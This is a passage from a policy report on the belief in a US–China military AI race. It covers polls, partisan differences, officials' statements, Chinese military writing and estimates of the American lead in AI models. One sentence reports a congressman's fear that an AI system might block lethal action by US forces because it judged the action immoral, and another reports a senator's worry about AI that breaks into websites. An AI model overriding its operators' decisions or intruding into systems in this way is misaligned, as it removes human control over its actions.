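Respondents can also rate leadership as important without giving anything up. When Gallup asked people in the 2025 survey to choose between speed and safety, 80 percent wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development was slower, and only 9 percent wanted to develop AI as fast as possible. Many people must therefore believe that leadership matters but that speed should not outweigh safeguards, which is also Slotkin's position.

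Respondents to that question might have assumed the United States would stay ahead anyway. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that in April 2026, a majority of registered voters preferred stricter rules for AI even if this might mean giving up the lead to China. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats and independents were.

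A third poll, from March 2026, found more support for guardrails on AI than for the view that it was important for America to lead China in technology, as Jones (2026) reported in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations that wants limits on AI, sponsored the poll. The word "guardrails" also sounds appealing, and people may have different rules in mind when they hear it.

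These questions were about AI in general, and people might make a different choice about weapons. A voter who wants strict rules for chatbots could still want the Pentagon to field drones quickly. But most people who had to choose between speed and safety chose safety, which is evidence against treating the public's desire to lead as permission to drop safeguards.

### Where the parties differ

In Gallup's 2025 survey, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support AI-enabled weapons. They were also more likely to expect AI to have a positive effect on national security (44 percent versus 31 percent).

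The polling firm Morning Consult asked 1,976 adults more specific questions in February 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over military use of its models. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, sponsored the poll. The first five rows of the table come from ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), and the last comes from the Maryland survey.

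| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons | 16% | 35% |
| Research and develop them, even if the US does not deploy them | 72% | 79% |
| A human should always make the final decision to use lethal force | 81% | 81% |
| Very concerned about weapons that select and fire on targets without human involvement | 63% | 49% |
| Very concerned about other nations using AI for military purposes against the US | 55% | 55% |
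| Work towards a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons | 77% | 75% |

Democrats and Republicans were equally likely to be very concerned about other nations' military AI, but they differed by 19 points on deployment. The perceived threat from foreign military AI therefore probably explains little of that gap. Republicans may value having the weapons more, or they may worry less about what could go wrong. Similarly, among the local officials Hatz and colleagues surveyed in 2022, the parties had almost the same expectations of war but different views on regulation.

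The wording of a question also affects how large the partisan gap looks. The question about research described it as a way to understand the technology and defend against enemies who might use it. That gave respondents a reason to agree, and majorities in both parties did. Another question gave respondents a choice between developing the weapons to stay ahead of adversaries and banning them as dangerous and unethical. Among Republicans, 48 percent chose development and 34 percent chose a ban.

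Some answers seem to conflict. At least 16 percent of Republicans must have both supported deploying AI-controlled weapons and wanted a human to make every final decision to kill. They may have imagined a weapon that finds its own target but waits for approval. A politician who cites the 35 percent as support for fully autonomous weapons would be misreading these respondents' views.

A second Morning Consult poll, of 2,200 adults in March 2026, was sponsored by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favours limits on AI. The questionnaire published by ARI (2026) combined safeguards against domestic mass surveillance and against fully autonomous weapons in a single question. Someone who cared only about surveillance could have answered yes, so the figure in the title of ARI's *Three quarters of Americans support limits on AI surveillance autonomous weapons* (2026)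 is not a reliable estimate of support for limits on weapons.

### American and Chinese opinion

In the nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues, Chinese respondents rated all six military uses of AI as more appropriate than Americans did. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Use of AI | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.22 | 5.50 |
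| Recommending safe evacuation routes | 5.15 | 5.47 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.99 | 5.52 |
| Identifying possible targets for later air strikes | 4.85 | 5.41 |
| Suggesting ways to attack during combat | 4.83 | 5.40 |
| Destroying enemy units without human intervention | 4.31 | 4.98 |

The difference between the countries was 0.28 points for satellite images and 0.67 for the autonomous defence system, so Americans' support fell more than Chinese respondents' as the uses became more lethal and autonomous. Jungherr and colleagues warn that national averages are approximate, because people in different countries may use the scale differently. Chinese respondents may also have been reluctant to criticise their armed forces in a survey.

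Average support across all six uses was 5.39 in China and 4.88 in the United States. Differences in how people see AI's benefits to society explain more of this gap than differences in hawkishness do. Chinese respondents scored 0.69 points higher on perceived benefits and 0.38 points higher on hawkishness. Multiplying these differences by the slopes Jungherr and colleagues estimated (0.45 and 0.17) gives about 0.31 points from perceived benefits and 0.06 from hawkishness. This calculation is rough because it assumes that the slopes are the same in both countries and that they reflect causes.

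The results are similar when the comparison uses standard deviations. Respondents one standard deviation above average in perceived benefits were 0.63 points more supportive of military AI, while the same difference in hawkishness corresponded to 0.23 points. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions had almost no relationship with support for the six uses combined, but it lowered support for the autonomous lethal system by 0.17 points. Perceived benefits raised support for that system by 0.74 points.

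The positive link between perceived risk and support was also stronger for the autonomous system (0.19 points) than for all six uses (0.13 points). DiGiuseppe and colleagues' experiment makes it more plausible that people who see AI as dangerous support its military use because they expect rivals to build it.

Two other results from the nine countries fit that explanation less well. People with more confidence in the international order were more supportive of military AI, but if people supported it because the world is dangerous, supporters should have less confidence in that order. Trust in China had no clear relationship with support in any country, including the United States. If fear of China were a major reason for Americans to support military AI, those who distrusted China should have been noticeably more supportive.

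An American might trust China to behave responsibly and still want to stay ahead of it, however, so trust is not the same as belief in a race. Nearly everyone may also have heard that the two countries are competing, in which case differences in trust would have little effect on support for military AI. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia were slightly more supportive of military AI, so views of a particular rival can matter.

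### From the public to officials

In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), the political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared 162 pairs of results from experiments conducted with both political elites and ordinary citizens. He concluded that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions. He also analysed decades of American opinion on foreign policy, and found that many differences in attitudes reflected the kinds of people who become elites more than their expertise.

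If military AI follows the same pattern, news of a rival's weapon should raise support among officials as it does among the public. But officials' initial level of support could be different. Gallup found that men and older adults supported AI-enabled weapons more, and RAND found that both groups valued American leadership in AI more. A legislature with many older men might therefore support military AI more than the public does, even if its members knew no more about it.

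Kertzer's result is an average across many topics and many kinds of elite, so elites and the public may still differ in particular cases. For example, the cadets in the aircraft identification task paid much more attention to an adviser's testing than civilians did. Experiments with elites are often small, and the officials who agree to take part may be unusually curious or willing to change their minds.

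If officials respond differently from the public, the most likely reason is that they know more about military AI. In ITIF's poll, 56 percent of adults had heard little or nothing about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In France, 28.5 percent of Jungherr and colleagues' respondents said they could not assess any of the six military uses. A sentence about a rival's programme can have a large effect on people who have barely considered the subject. A senator on the Armed Services Committee would learn nothing new from it, and she might ask how many weapons the rival had built and whether they worked. But she may have heard the race argument so often that it has already shaped her views, and an experiment would not detect that effect.

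Public opinion can also influence officials directly, because politicians want to be re-elected. A working paper from the Middlebury Institute of International Studies (abstract published in National Affairs) describes an experiment with American and British government employees and British members of parliament. The researchers gave them realistic scenarios and varied how much of the public supported a nuclear strike.

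The same design would suit a study of military AI. Researchers could vary what they told legislators about public support for an autonomous weapon and, separately, about a rival's programme. This would show whether legislators were responding to voters or to the rival.

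## Speeches, hearings and strategy documents

Researchers can use records of what officials say about an AI race to learn which arguments the officials make, to which audiences and how often. These records cannot establish what officials privately believe or whether an argument changed a decision.

Private remarks can help show what officials believe. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes reporters who had background conversations with senior Biden administration officials. The officials raised ethics, misinformation and job losses, but in private they were "unusually blunt" that every move was meant to keep China from getting ahead. If that account is right, the administration publicly understated its belief in the race. But the officials may have wanted to sound tough on China to reporters.

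Officials' statements can also be checked against their budgets. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink wrote in the Department of the Air Force's *DAF AI Strategy* that "we must accelerate". On 19 May 2026, another Air Force official told a Senate Armed Services subcommittee that the service "took some near-term risk" in research on autonomous AI, which in Pentagon language means spending less on it. An Army official said much the same about autonomy and expected private companies to fill the gap. The transcript is the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026). The Pentagon as a whole was asking for far more money for autonomous weapons, so Meink may well have meant what he wrote. Still, anyone who used his call for urgency to predict his service's spending on this research would probably have been wrong.

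### Counting race language

To find out whether talk of an AI race is growing, and in which party, a researcher would need a large set of hearings and speeches, and coders who did not know each speaker's party. Existing studies meet only some of these requirements.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats controlled the Senate. The hearings had 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She recorded who testified, what stories participants told about AI, and which rules they used those stories to support. Most witnesses represented the technology industry. Participants dismissed other ways of governing AI as anything from infeasible to anti-American, and calling them anti-American is close to arguing that an AI race must be won. But her study is a close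 reading of one subcommittee's hearings, so it doesn't show a trend over time or compare the parties. The hearings also covered subjects such as journalism and election deepfakes, and none was specifically about military AI.

*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) found that mentions of AI in legislation, committee reports and congressional research reports more than tripled between the Congress of 2017–2018 and that of 2019–2020. It does not measure how often these documents described a race. A count of the phrase "AI race" would probably have risen too, simply because legislators were talking more about AI, so the useful figure would be the share of passages about AI that describe a race.

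A computer search for the phrase "AI race" would give a misleading share of officials who believe the race must be won. Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Representative Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, complained that calls to win the AI race with China had become "commonplace" and asked what strategies lay behind them. Beall (2025), a witness before a House committee, said the country was in two races, one with China and one of "humanity against time and our own creation". The search would group both men with Representative Andy Barr, who said America was "on the precipice of losing the AI race". It would also miss Senator Ted Cruz's 2016 warning that "ceding leadership" in AI to China and Russia could harm national security, because that sentence does not contain the word "race".

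### Seven officials and four claims

The table compares recent statements by seven officials, most of them from 2026, with the four claims that make up the race belief. A dash means the official did not address the claim in those statements.

| Official | Rivalry | Stakes | Winnability | Should speed outweigh safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameron Stanley, Pentagon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Opposes slowing AI development |
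| Emil Michael, Pentagon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Wants weapons policy to change with the threat |
| Troy Meink, Air Force | Yes | Yes | Yes | Wants leaders to "dismantle barriers" |
| Senator Joni Ernst, Republican | Yes | Yes | – | No, wants oversight to keep up |
| Representative Brian Mast, Republican | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Senator Elissa Slotkin, Democrat | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, wants limits in law |
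| Senator Richard Blumenthal, Democrat | – | – | – | No, wants the Pentagon to assess risks |

The table covers prominent people whose remarks reached the news or a hearing transcript, so it can't be used to estimate how common each view is. Another reader might code some entries differently. Meink's and Blumenthal's remarks come partly from Népszava, a Hungarian newspaper that translated a Politico report, so the wording may have changed in translation. In that account, Meink called AI a race the United States could not lose.

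None of the three Pentagon officials said outright in these statements that speed should outweigh safeguards. Stanley acknowledged that integrating any technology carries risks. Michael said that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, "absolutely needs updating", partly because of what adversaries might do, but he also said it should remain consistent with American values. An update could loosen the rules for some weapons and tighten them for others. At the same hearing, the Army's Chris Manning came closer to putting speed first when he listed "speed is more important than perfection" among the principles of a new Army technology programme. But that principle could mean accepting drones with a short battery life or drones that mistake civilians for soldiers, and only the second would involve safeguards.

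According to Népszava, Blumenthal warned that an AI system that breaks into websites and disrupts other systems could be as dangerous at the Pentagon as anywhere else. He said the Pentagon could assess such risks very well but had so far avoided that responsibility. A senator could hold this view and still be as worried about China as Meink is, so Blumenthal's dashes do not mean that he rejects the race.

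Two officials also argued for moving faster while describing the race in opposite ways. Ernst opened the May hearing by saying that China was "rapidly closing the gap" in AI. Michael later told her subcommittee that, in the latest government evaluation, the American lead had grown by a few months. He and Slotkin both put it at six to 12 months. Ernst and Michael may have had different measures in mind, and checking their claims would require capability data. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, a country with a growing lead should be more willing to spend time on safety. An official who would urge speed whether the lead was shrinking or growing needs a reason other than the size of the lead.

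### What each side wants the race to justify

Legislators have cited the AI race in arguments over many policies. According to Roll Call, Barr used it to argue for coal power, and Representative Brett Guthrie used it to argue for a bill that would let the president waive environmental rules for mineral refineries. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Cruz as saying that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Representative Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat, cited the race to criticise the Trump administration for allowing exports of some AI chips to China. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the competition "is real" but that politicians use it "to unlock" policies that need to be judged on their own merits.

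Officials can share the premise and still disagree about policy, as the dispute over chips shows. At the May hearing, Slotkin asked Michael why the administration was selling advanced Nvidia chips to a rival that stole American technology. He replied that some in the technology industry think older chips keep Chinese companies dependent on American products and reduce their incentive to make their own. Slotkin asked for evidence. Michael said that China could not reverse-engineer the chips and that the planned exports amounted to fewer chips than the largest American data centre uses. If he is right, the sales would do less harm, but neither point is evidence that dependence would slow China's own chip industry.

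This split does not follow party lines. Mast, a Republican committee chairman, also wants to keep advanced chips from China, and has said that doing so would let the United States "stay ahead in this race" (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026).

Slotkin made a similar argument about Hegseth's decision to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk and order the armed services to stop using its models. She could not see why a country trying to win would exclude one of its top three AI companies. Senator Gary Peters, a fellow Michigan Democrat, thought the Pentagon needed access to every leading model. Michael answered that Anthropic's contract barred the military from using its models to develop weapons, manage battles, direct missile interceptions or target an enemy's military infrastructure. He said a good model that the military could not use for those purposes was "a nonviable product for the warfighter".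 Peters asked to see the contract, which was not public.

Both sides in that exchange could claim to be trying to win, but the senators thought winning required the most capable models, while Michael thought it required models without such limits on their use. Officials inside the government disagreed too. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), senior officials at the National Security Agency argued that finding and repairing weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without Anthropic's Mythos model.

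The parties differed more on safeguards, though members did not divide strictly along party lines. Slotkin argued for more oversight by comparing AI to the nuclear race, when Congress had not left nuclear weapons to private companies. She added that the United States had begun arms control talks with the Soviet Union without trusting it. Ernst, a Republican, worried that the Pentagon's rules "probably lag behind" its autonomous weapons, and said she did not want anyone to mistake oversight for opposition. Peters pressed Michael to field defensive lasers against drone swarms sooner than the planned 36 months, but did not propose skipping any tests.

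Two prominent figures took positions opposite to those expected of their parties. Vice President JD Vance, a Republican, warned Air Force cadets not to "submit" to AI (Stassis, 2026, *Vance advises Air Force Academy graduates to not concede decision making*). Frank Kendall, Air Force secretary under Biden, said "Let the AI do it" when comparing machines with human operators (Stassis, 2026, *'Let the AI do it'*). It is unclear from these short remarks which decisions each man had in mind, but they are a reason not to treat human control as a Democratic cause.

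Worry about losing control of AI can even be a reason to want fewer restrictions on it. At a House roundtable in April 2026, Representative John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that an AI system might stop American forces from taking lethal action because it judged the action immoral, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026). Like Slotkin, he wanted people to remain in charge, but she was worried about a machine killing without permission.

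When officials talk about speed, they usually mean buying and fielding systems faster, but at a House hearing in May, Stanley was talking about the speed of combat itself. He said AI had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran, and that "What once took days now takes seconds", according to IANS's *AI arms race drives Pentagon overhaul*. That is about 340 targets a day. Several lawmakers raised concerns about civilian harm, and officials replied that human decisions remained central. A promise not to skip tests would not answer those lawmakers, because even a thoroughly tested system can leave a commander with too little time to check its advice.

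Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, differs most from the others. In September he introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development, and he has called on Trump and Xi to negotiate an international pause, according to MeriTalk. Trump argued that China would benefit from American restrictions. That objection is strong against a pause by one country but much weaker against one that both countries observe and can verify.

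### Chinese and European language

Chinese military writers mostly describe catching up with the United States. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examines 140 articles from 1988 to 2022. Ninety of them mention the United States, and in a software count its name appeared more often than those of all other countries combined. Some of the writers thought China was also behind Israel and Russia in putting military AI to practical use.

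People who think their country is behind in military AI can feel as much urgency as those who think it is ahead. Wang Li, who worked for the China Electronics Technology Group, wrote in 2017 that the leading military powers expected the next arms race to be about machine intelligence. "Being backward means being under the control of others," he warned. His article contains the rivalry and stakes claims, and something close to the speed claim, since he thought China "urgently needs to catch up". Other writers called military AI a "necessary" option despite doubts about its safety and reliability. These articles differ from Stanley's and Meink's statements mainly because the writers did not think their own country was ahead.

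The few sceptics in the collection worried more about wasted effort than about ethics. Li Hao and Du Yanbo, for example, argued that reforms based on a vague idea of AI would set back the modernisation of China's armed forces. Their argument that a country can lose by hurrying would make sense to an American official who wants to win.

In its diplomacy, China has repeatedly called for rules on military AI, and in 2023 it published a Global AI Governance Initiative. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* treats these as stated commitments that China's actions may or may not match. The initiative contains an appeal for common rules, not the military aims of the 2017 national plan. American officials also speak of both competition and cooperation, as Bessent did when he mentioned the race and the agreement with Xi.

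European institutions also use race language, but less often about weapons. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that the AI race was far from over, but her speech was largely about industry and research. In 2018, the European Parliament passed a resolution urging negotiations on a binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it is weak evidence of how European governments would weigh speed against safety in their own armed forces.

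### Does race talk create the race?

Some critics think officials are helping to create the race they describe. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined the risks of describing AI development as a race in a 2018 conference paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a stronger criticism, that the story of a US–China race for global dominance began as "a fiction" and largely remains one. On this view, a race needs two competitors who are trying to win, but almost everyone promoting the idea is Western, and the real race to build human-level AI is between American companies.

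Part of the critique concerns who benefits from talk of a race. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a co-author of Ó hÉigeartaigh's describes technology companies promoting the race in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers who favour regulating AI start talking about beating the Chinese once he brings up China, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*. If he is right, talk of a race changes what officials say. But this is his own account of how he persuades people, and a legislator who agrees with him in a meeting may still vote for regulation. Cruz's 2016 warning also shows that some officials were worried about Chinese AI years before chatbots made AI regulation a major issue for these companies.

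Critics fear that the race has become a reason to remove controls on military AI. The Nation (2026) argues that the Pentagon's haste "will almost certainly lead to flawed weapons systems" and a faster arms race. This is a prediction from a magazine that opposes the policy, but the harm it describes could occur whether or not the rivalry is real.

Defenders of race language reply that officials are describing a competition that already exists. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* assumes that the American and Chinese militaries are in an AI race, and argues that the side that adopts AI more successfully will win. It also argues that the Pentagon need not choose between adopting AI faster and using it responsibly. Someone can therefore fully accept that the rivalry exists and still share part of The Nation's complaint.

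In the Chinese articles, Wang and others wrote about an arms race and the danger of falling behind. This counts against the claim that only Westerners talk this way, at least about military AI. The articles contain less about a race to superintelligence, and none is later than 2022, so the "fiction" argument may still be right about that race.

It is hard to tell whether American words or American actions drove the Chinese response, but China might have responded in much the same way if American politicians had never used the word "race", as long as the programmes had gone ahead. The Third Offset strategy and the White House papers that spurred Chinese strategists were official statements, but they announced plans and research priorities. AlphaGo's victories, which also spurred them, were not statements. As early as 1988, a Chinese author who had studied American decision-support software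 urged his country to have "some sense of urgency".

To test whether China reacts to American rhetoric or to American programmes, a researcher could compare Chinese military writing on AI after speeches that announced nothing new with such writing after programmes that began quietly. An increase after the speeches would support critics of the rhetoric. An increase only after the programmes would suggest that officials who want to avoid a race should worry more about what they build than what they say. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* raises the more hopeful possibility that Chinese strategists, who study and often copy American practice, might also copy American rules on testing and human control, provided the Pentagon is seen to follow them.

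## Capability data and past arms-race scares

Believing something true on good evidence does not make an official biased, even if the belief suits her party or her agency's budget. Anyone who attributes the belief in an AI race to politics should therefore check how much of it is accurate. Researchers can count China's AI contracts and test its public models, but they have much more trouble estimating how much a lead in AI would help an army.

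### China's effort

The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) called China "the most capable competitor in the AI space" in its annual threat assessment, published in March. It judged that China aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030, the target year in China's 2017 plan.

Purchases are better evidence than plans, which take little effort to write. Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy, researchers at Georgetown University, searched Chinese military purchasing records from 2020 for their report *Harnessed Lightning* (2021). They found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment, with uses such as intelligence analysis and autonomous vehicles, and estimated that the Chinese military was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on AI. They could see only public contracts, so they probably missed the most sensitive work. They may also have counted some ordinary software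 that suppliers had labelled as AI.

Some Chinese military AI is far from lethal. The Cipher Brief reported that the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, found that the Chinese military was using DeepSeek's AI to modernise its healthcare system. An official who hears only that China's military uses DeepSeek might imagine something more threatening.

China also competes in research. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that, according to Stanford University's latest AI Index, China accounts for 41 percent of top research papers, while the United States has more of the leading models (50 to China's 30).

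The rivalry claim is therefore well supported. But the U.S. Intelligence Community also wrote that the American lead was "driving other global powers to build competitive AI ecosystems of their own". If so, some of China's effort responds to American strength, and reading all of it as aggression would be the attribution error Kahneman and Renshon described.

The agencies also gave little support to the idea of an imminent deadline. They judged that China's leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and have no fixed timeline for unification, and that the Chinese military is probably making "steady but uneven progress" on the forces it would need. However, The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that the assessment understates cyber risks and China's strategy towards Taiwan.

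The agencies work for a president who has made winning the race official policy, which may influence their assessments. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) gives some grounds for suspecting this. In 2024, under President Biden, intelligence leaders spoke at length about AI in election interference and disinformation. By 2026, after the Trump administration had dismantled programmes against misinformation, they barely mentioned either. Their concern about military competition has been steadier. The 2024 assessment already described AI as a possible source of new materials for the Chinese and Russian armed forces, and the 2025 assessment included China's 2030 goal.

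The agencies also did not endorse the speed claim. They wrote that people must keep control of AI, and that its risks in military and intelligence work need careful engineering before anyone deploys it widely. Gabbard (2026), then Trump's director of national intelligence, repeated the point about human control to the Senate Intelligence Committee in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*.

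### The size of the American lead

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many test results into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. CAISI, a Commerce Department centre that tests AI models, has also compared American and Chinese systems. The estimates below include those from Epoch AI and CAISI, one that DeepSeek gave for its own model, and one that the Pentagon's Emil Michael gave the Senate in May 2026.

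| Source of the estimate | What it compares | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Best American and best Chinese models | 7 months on average since 2023 (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Best closed and best open-weight models | 4 months, or 8 points on the index |
| CAISI, April 2026 | The frontier and DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek, 2026 | The best American models and its own V4 | About 3 to 6 months |
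| Stanford AI Index, 2026 | Top American and top Chinese models | 2.7 percent |
| Emil Michael, May 2026 | Not specified | 6 to 12 months |

The second row is only a rough guide to China. Open-weight models are models that anyone can download and run. Nearly all the leading Chinese models have been open-weight and the best American ones closed, but Google also publishes open models, and the Chinese company Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed.

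CAISI and DeepSeek disagree about how far the same model trails American ones. They may only have chosen different tests, though an American agency might like to find a large American lead and a Chinese company a small one. Michael's figure may not be independent of CAISI's. The Cipher Brief reported that the government evaluation he cited to senators came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI. He may also have meant more than test scores, since he attributed the lead to chips, power, innovation and investment.

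Even with one set of scores, the gap in months depends on how an analyst measures it. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's data. That was slightly better than GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so an analyst could put Kimi a little over eight months behind. Counting from November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro became the first American model to score higher than 151.6, would make the gap five months.

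A third method uses the rate of progress to convert the gap in scores into months. On the day of Kimi's release, the best American model scored 157.7, which was 6.1 points higher than Kimi. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so Kimi was roughly five months behind. Three days later OpenAI released a better model, and the same calculation gave a gap of between six and seven months. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 sets out these three methods in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and prefers one based on trends, because companies release models at irregular intervals.

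Irregular progress probably also explains why Epoch AI could describe the same gap as four months and as 8 points, even though 8 points is about seven months of average progress. American models gained nearly 8 points between mid-November 2025 and early March 2026, so a rival 8 points behind could still match American models from four months earlier.

The "near parity" in Caixin Global's headline is based on the Stanford figure of 2.7 percent. A small percentage gap doesn't necessarily mean a short delay. When Kimi came out, its score was only 3.9 percent below the best American score, but it was five to eight months behind by the methods above.

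The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's confidence interval for Kimi runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the best American score that day. The estimates also cover only models that outsiders can test. Carlos Perez, a security researcher, told The Cipher Brief that China has models that are not public. American companies have unreleased models too, so the real gap could be smaller or larger.

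Together, the estimates suggest that in spring 2026 the best public American models were three months to a year ahead of the best public Chinese ones. American companies have kept a lead for more than three years, but they have not pulled away. This record supports officials who define "winning" as the United States staying a few months ahead, but not those who expect China to give up or fall permanently behind.

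None of the estimates measures military AI. A model that is better at mathematics may be no better at telling a tank from a bus in a sandstorm. Nand Mulchandani, the acting head of the Pentagon's AI centre, responded in July 2020 to some media reports that China had taken the lead in AI. He said that leadership in military AI "is inherently application specific and context specific", according to The Washington Times (2020). China could be ahead in drone swarms but behind in intelligence analysis, and a single number would not show that difference.

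### Why a better model may not make a stronger army

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, thinks "arms race" is the wrong description. He told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that AI accounted for roughly 1 percent of the American defence budget. In his view, the United States and China are in an adoption competition, in which the advantage goes to the armed forces that work out how to use AI, even if they did not get it first or have the best version. He gives the example of tanks in 1940, when France had about as many as Germany, and many of the French ones were better armed and armoured, but the German army had worked out how to use its tanks together.

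In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries' economies gained more from spreading technologies such as electricity and machine tools widely than from inventing them first, and that spreading them required many trained engineers. He and Allan Dafoe have also argued that electricity changed warfare gradually, over decades, and that AI will probably do the same.

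The Cipher Brief calls a lead of a few months "effectively meaningless" in military terms, because armed forces need years to absorb AI. In a hypothetical case, the United States has a model eight months before China does but takes three years to put it into service, while China takes two. China's forces would then have a comparable system four months before America's.

Many models also cannot be used everywhere soldiers operate. The Cipher Brief points out that most military AI needs a network connection, which an enemy would try to cut, and that the Pentagon can reach OpenAI's models only through the cloud. The article also cites the Stanford index, which ranks the United States 24th in the world for AI adoption, at 28 percent, behind Singapore at 61 percent and the United Arab Emirates at 54 percent. These figures describe civilian use and are a poor guide to military strength, since the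 Emirates ranks above the United States but has a far weaker military.

Scharre's 1 percent figure also no longer reflects American intentions. The Pentagon asked Congress to raise the budget of its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225 million in 2026 to $55 billion in 2027, according to The Cipher Brief. The larger sum would be roughly 4 to 6 percent of a defence budget of $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion. Much of the money would buy drones rather than the software that flies them, and Congress may not approve the request. But if Congress grants most of it, it will be harder to dismiss "arms race" as a description of American spending.

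The argument about adoption makes a Chinese model that nearly matches an American one less alarming, but it also gives the Pentagon a reason to hurry its own deployment. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that once models are "good enough", the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster, has better operational data and connects them to command systems. He also said that the Pentagon is held back partly by a lack of clear authorities, auditability and human accountability, so someone who agrees with him about speed would want to strengthen these safeguards.

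### The case that a short lead could be decisive

People who think a few months could matter are usually thinking of AI that armed forces would not need years to absorb. Cyber operations are the most plausible example. Armed forces could use a model that finds unknown weaknesses in an enemy's networks as soon as someone gave it access, without new vehicles or retrained soldiers. Scharre, who doubts that the wider competition is an arms race, also expects militaries to adopt AI fastest in cyberwarfare.

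A second version of the argument is that if AI models can speed up work on their successors, the leader might improve faster than its pursuer, and a six-month lead could grow instead of shrinking. On that view, past technologies such as electricity are a poor guide because they did not automate the research that improved them. The U.S. Intelligence Community wrote that leadership gives the United States a "first-mover advantage", but did not say how large that advantage is or how long it lasts.

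The value of a lead then depends on how quickly a rival can copy it. Michael told senators that Chinese companies were using "distillation", training their own models on the outputs of American ones, to reproduce them at a fraction of the cost. If distillation works well, a lead in models will not last long, and it is hard to see how it could be decisive. If it works badly, the lead is more valuable but under less threat. An official can still worry both that rivals will copy American models and that a short lead could be decisive, since a copy may arrive too late to prevent a single devastating cyberattack. But the official then needs to explain what the side in the lead would do with an advantage of a few months.

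The atomic bomb is a useful test of how much a country gains from a lead in weapons, because only the United States had the bomb from 1945 to 1949. This monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from tightening its control over Eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin. But the United States had few bombs at first and chose not to use them on the Soviet Union. A government more willing to threaten or attack might have gained much more from a four-year lead.

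American companies' lead in public models has lasted more than three years without any visible decisive military result. This is weak evidence against the claim that a lead would be decisive, because supporters of that claim mean systems more capable than most of those in the data. Officials who rely on the claim are making a forecast, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, much depends on whether that forecast is right.

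### The bomber gap and the missile gap

American officials have greatly overestimated a rival's forces before. At an air show near Moscow in July 1955, Western observers saw many more of the Soviet Union's new Bison bombers than expected. In the usual account, some of the planes had circled back and flown past again. In 1956 American intelligence agencies projected that the Soviet Union could have as many as 800 heavy bombers by about 1960. In 1960 it had fewer than 200, while the United States had more than 500 B-52s.

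Senator Stuart Symington, a Missouri Democrat who had been the first secretary of the Air Force, held hearings in 1956 on whether the United States was falling behind the Soviet Union. Congress then gave the Air Force about $900 million more than President Dwight Eisenhower, a Republican, had requested. That summer, American U-2 spy planes began to photograph Soviet airfields. They found no Bison bombers at the nine long-range bomber bases they covered, although the Air Force had believed the Soviet Union already had nearly 100.

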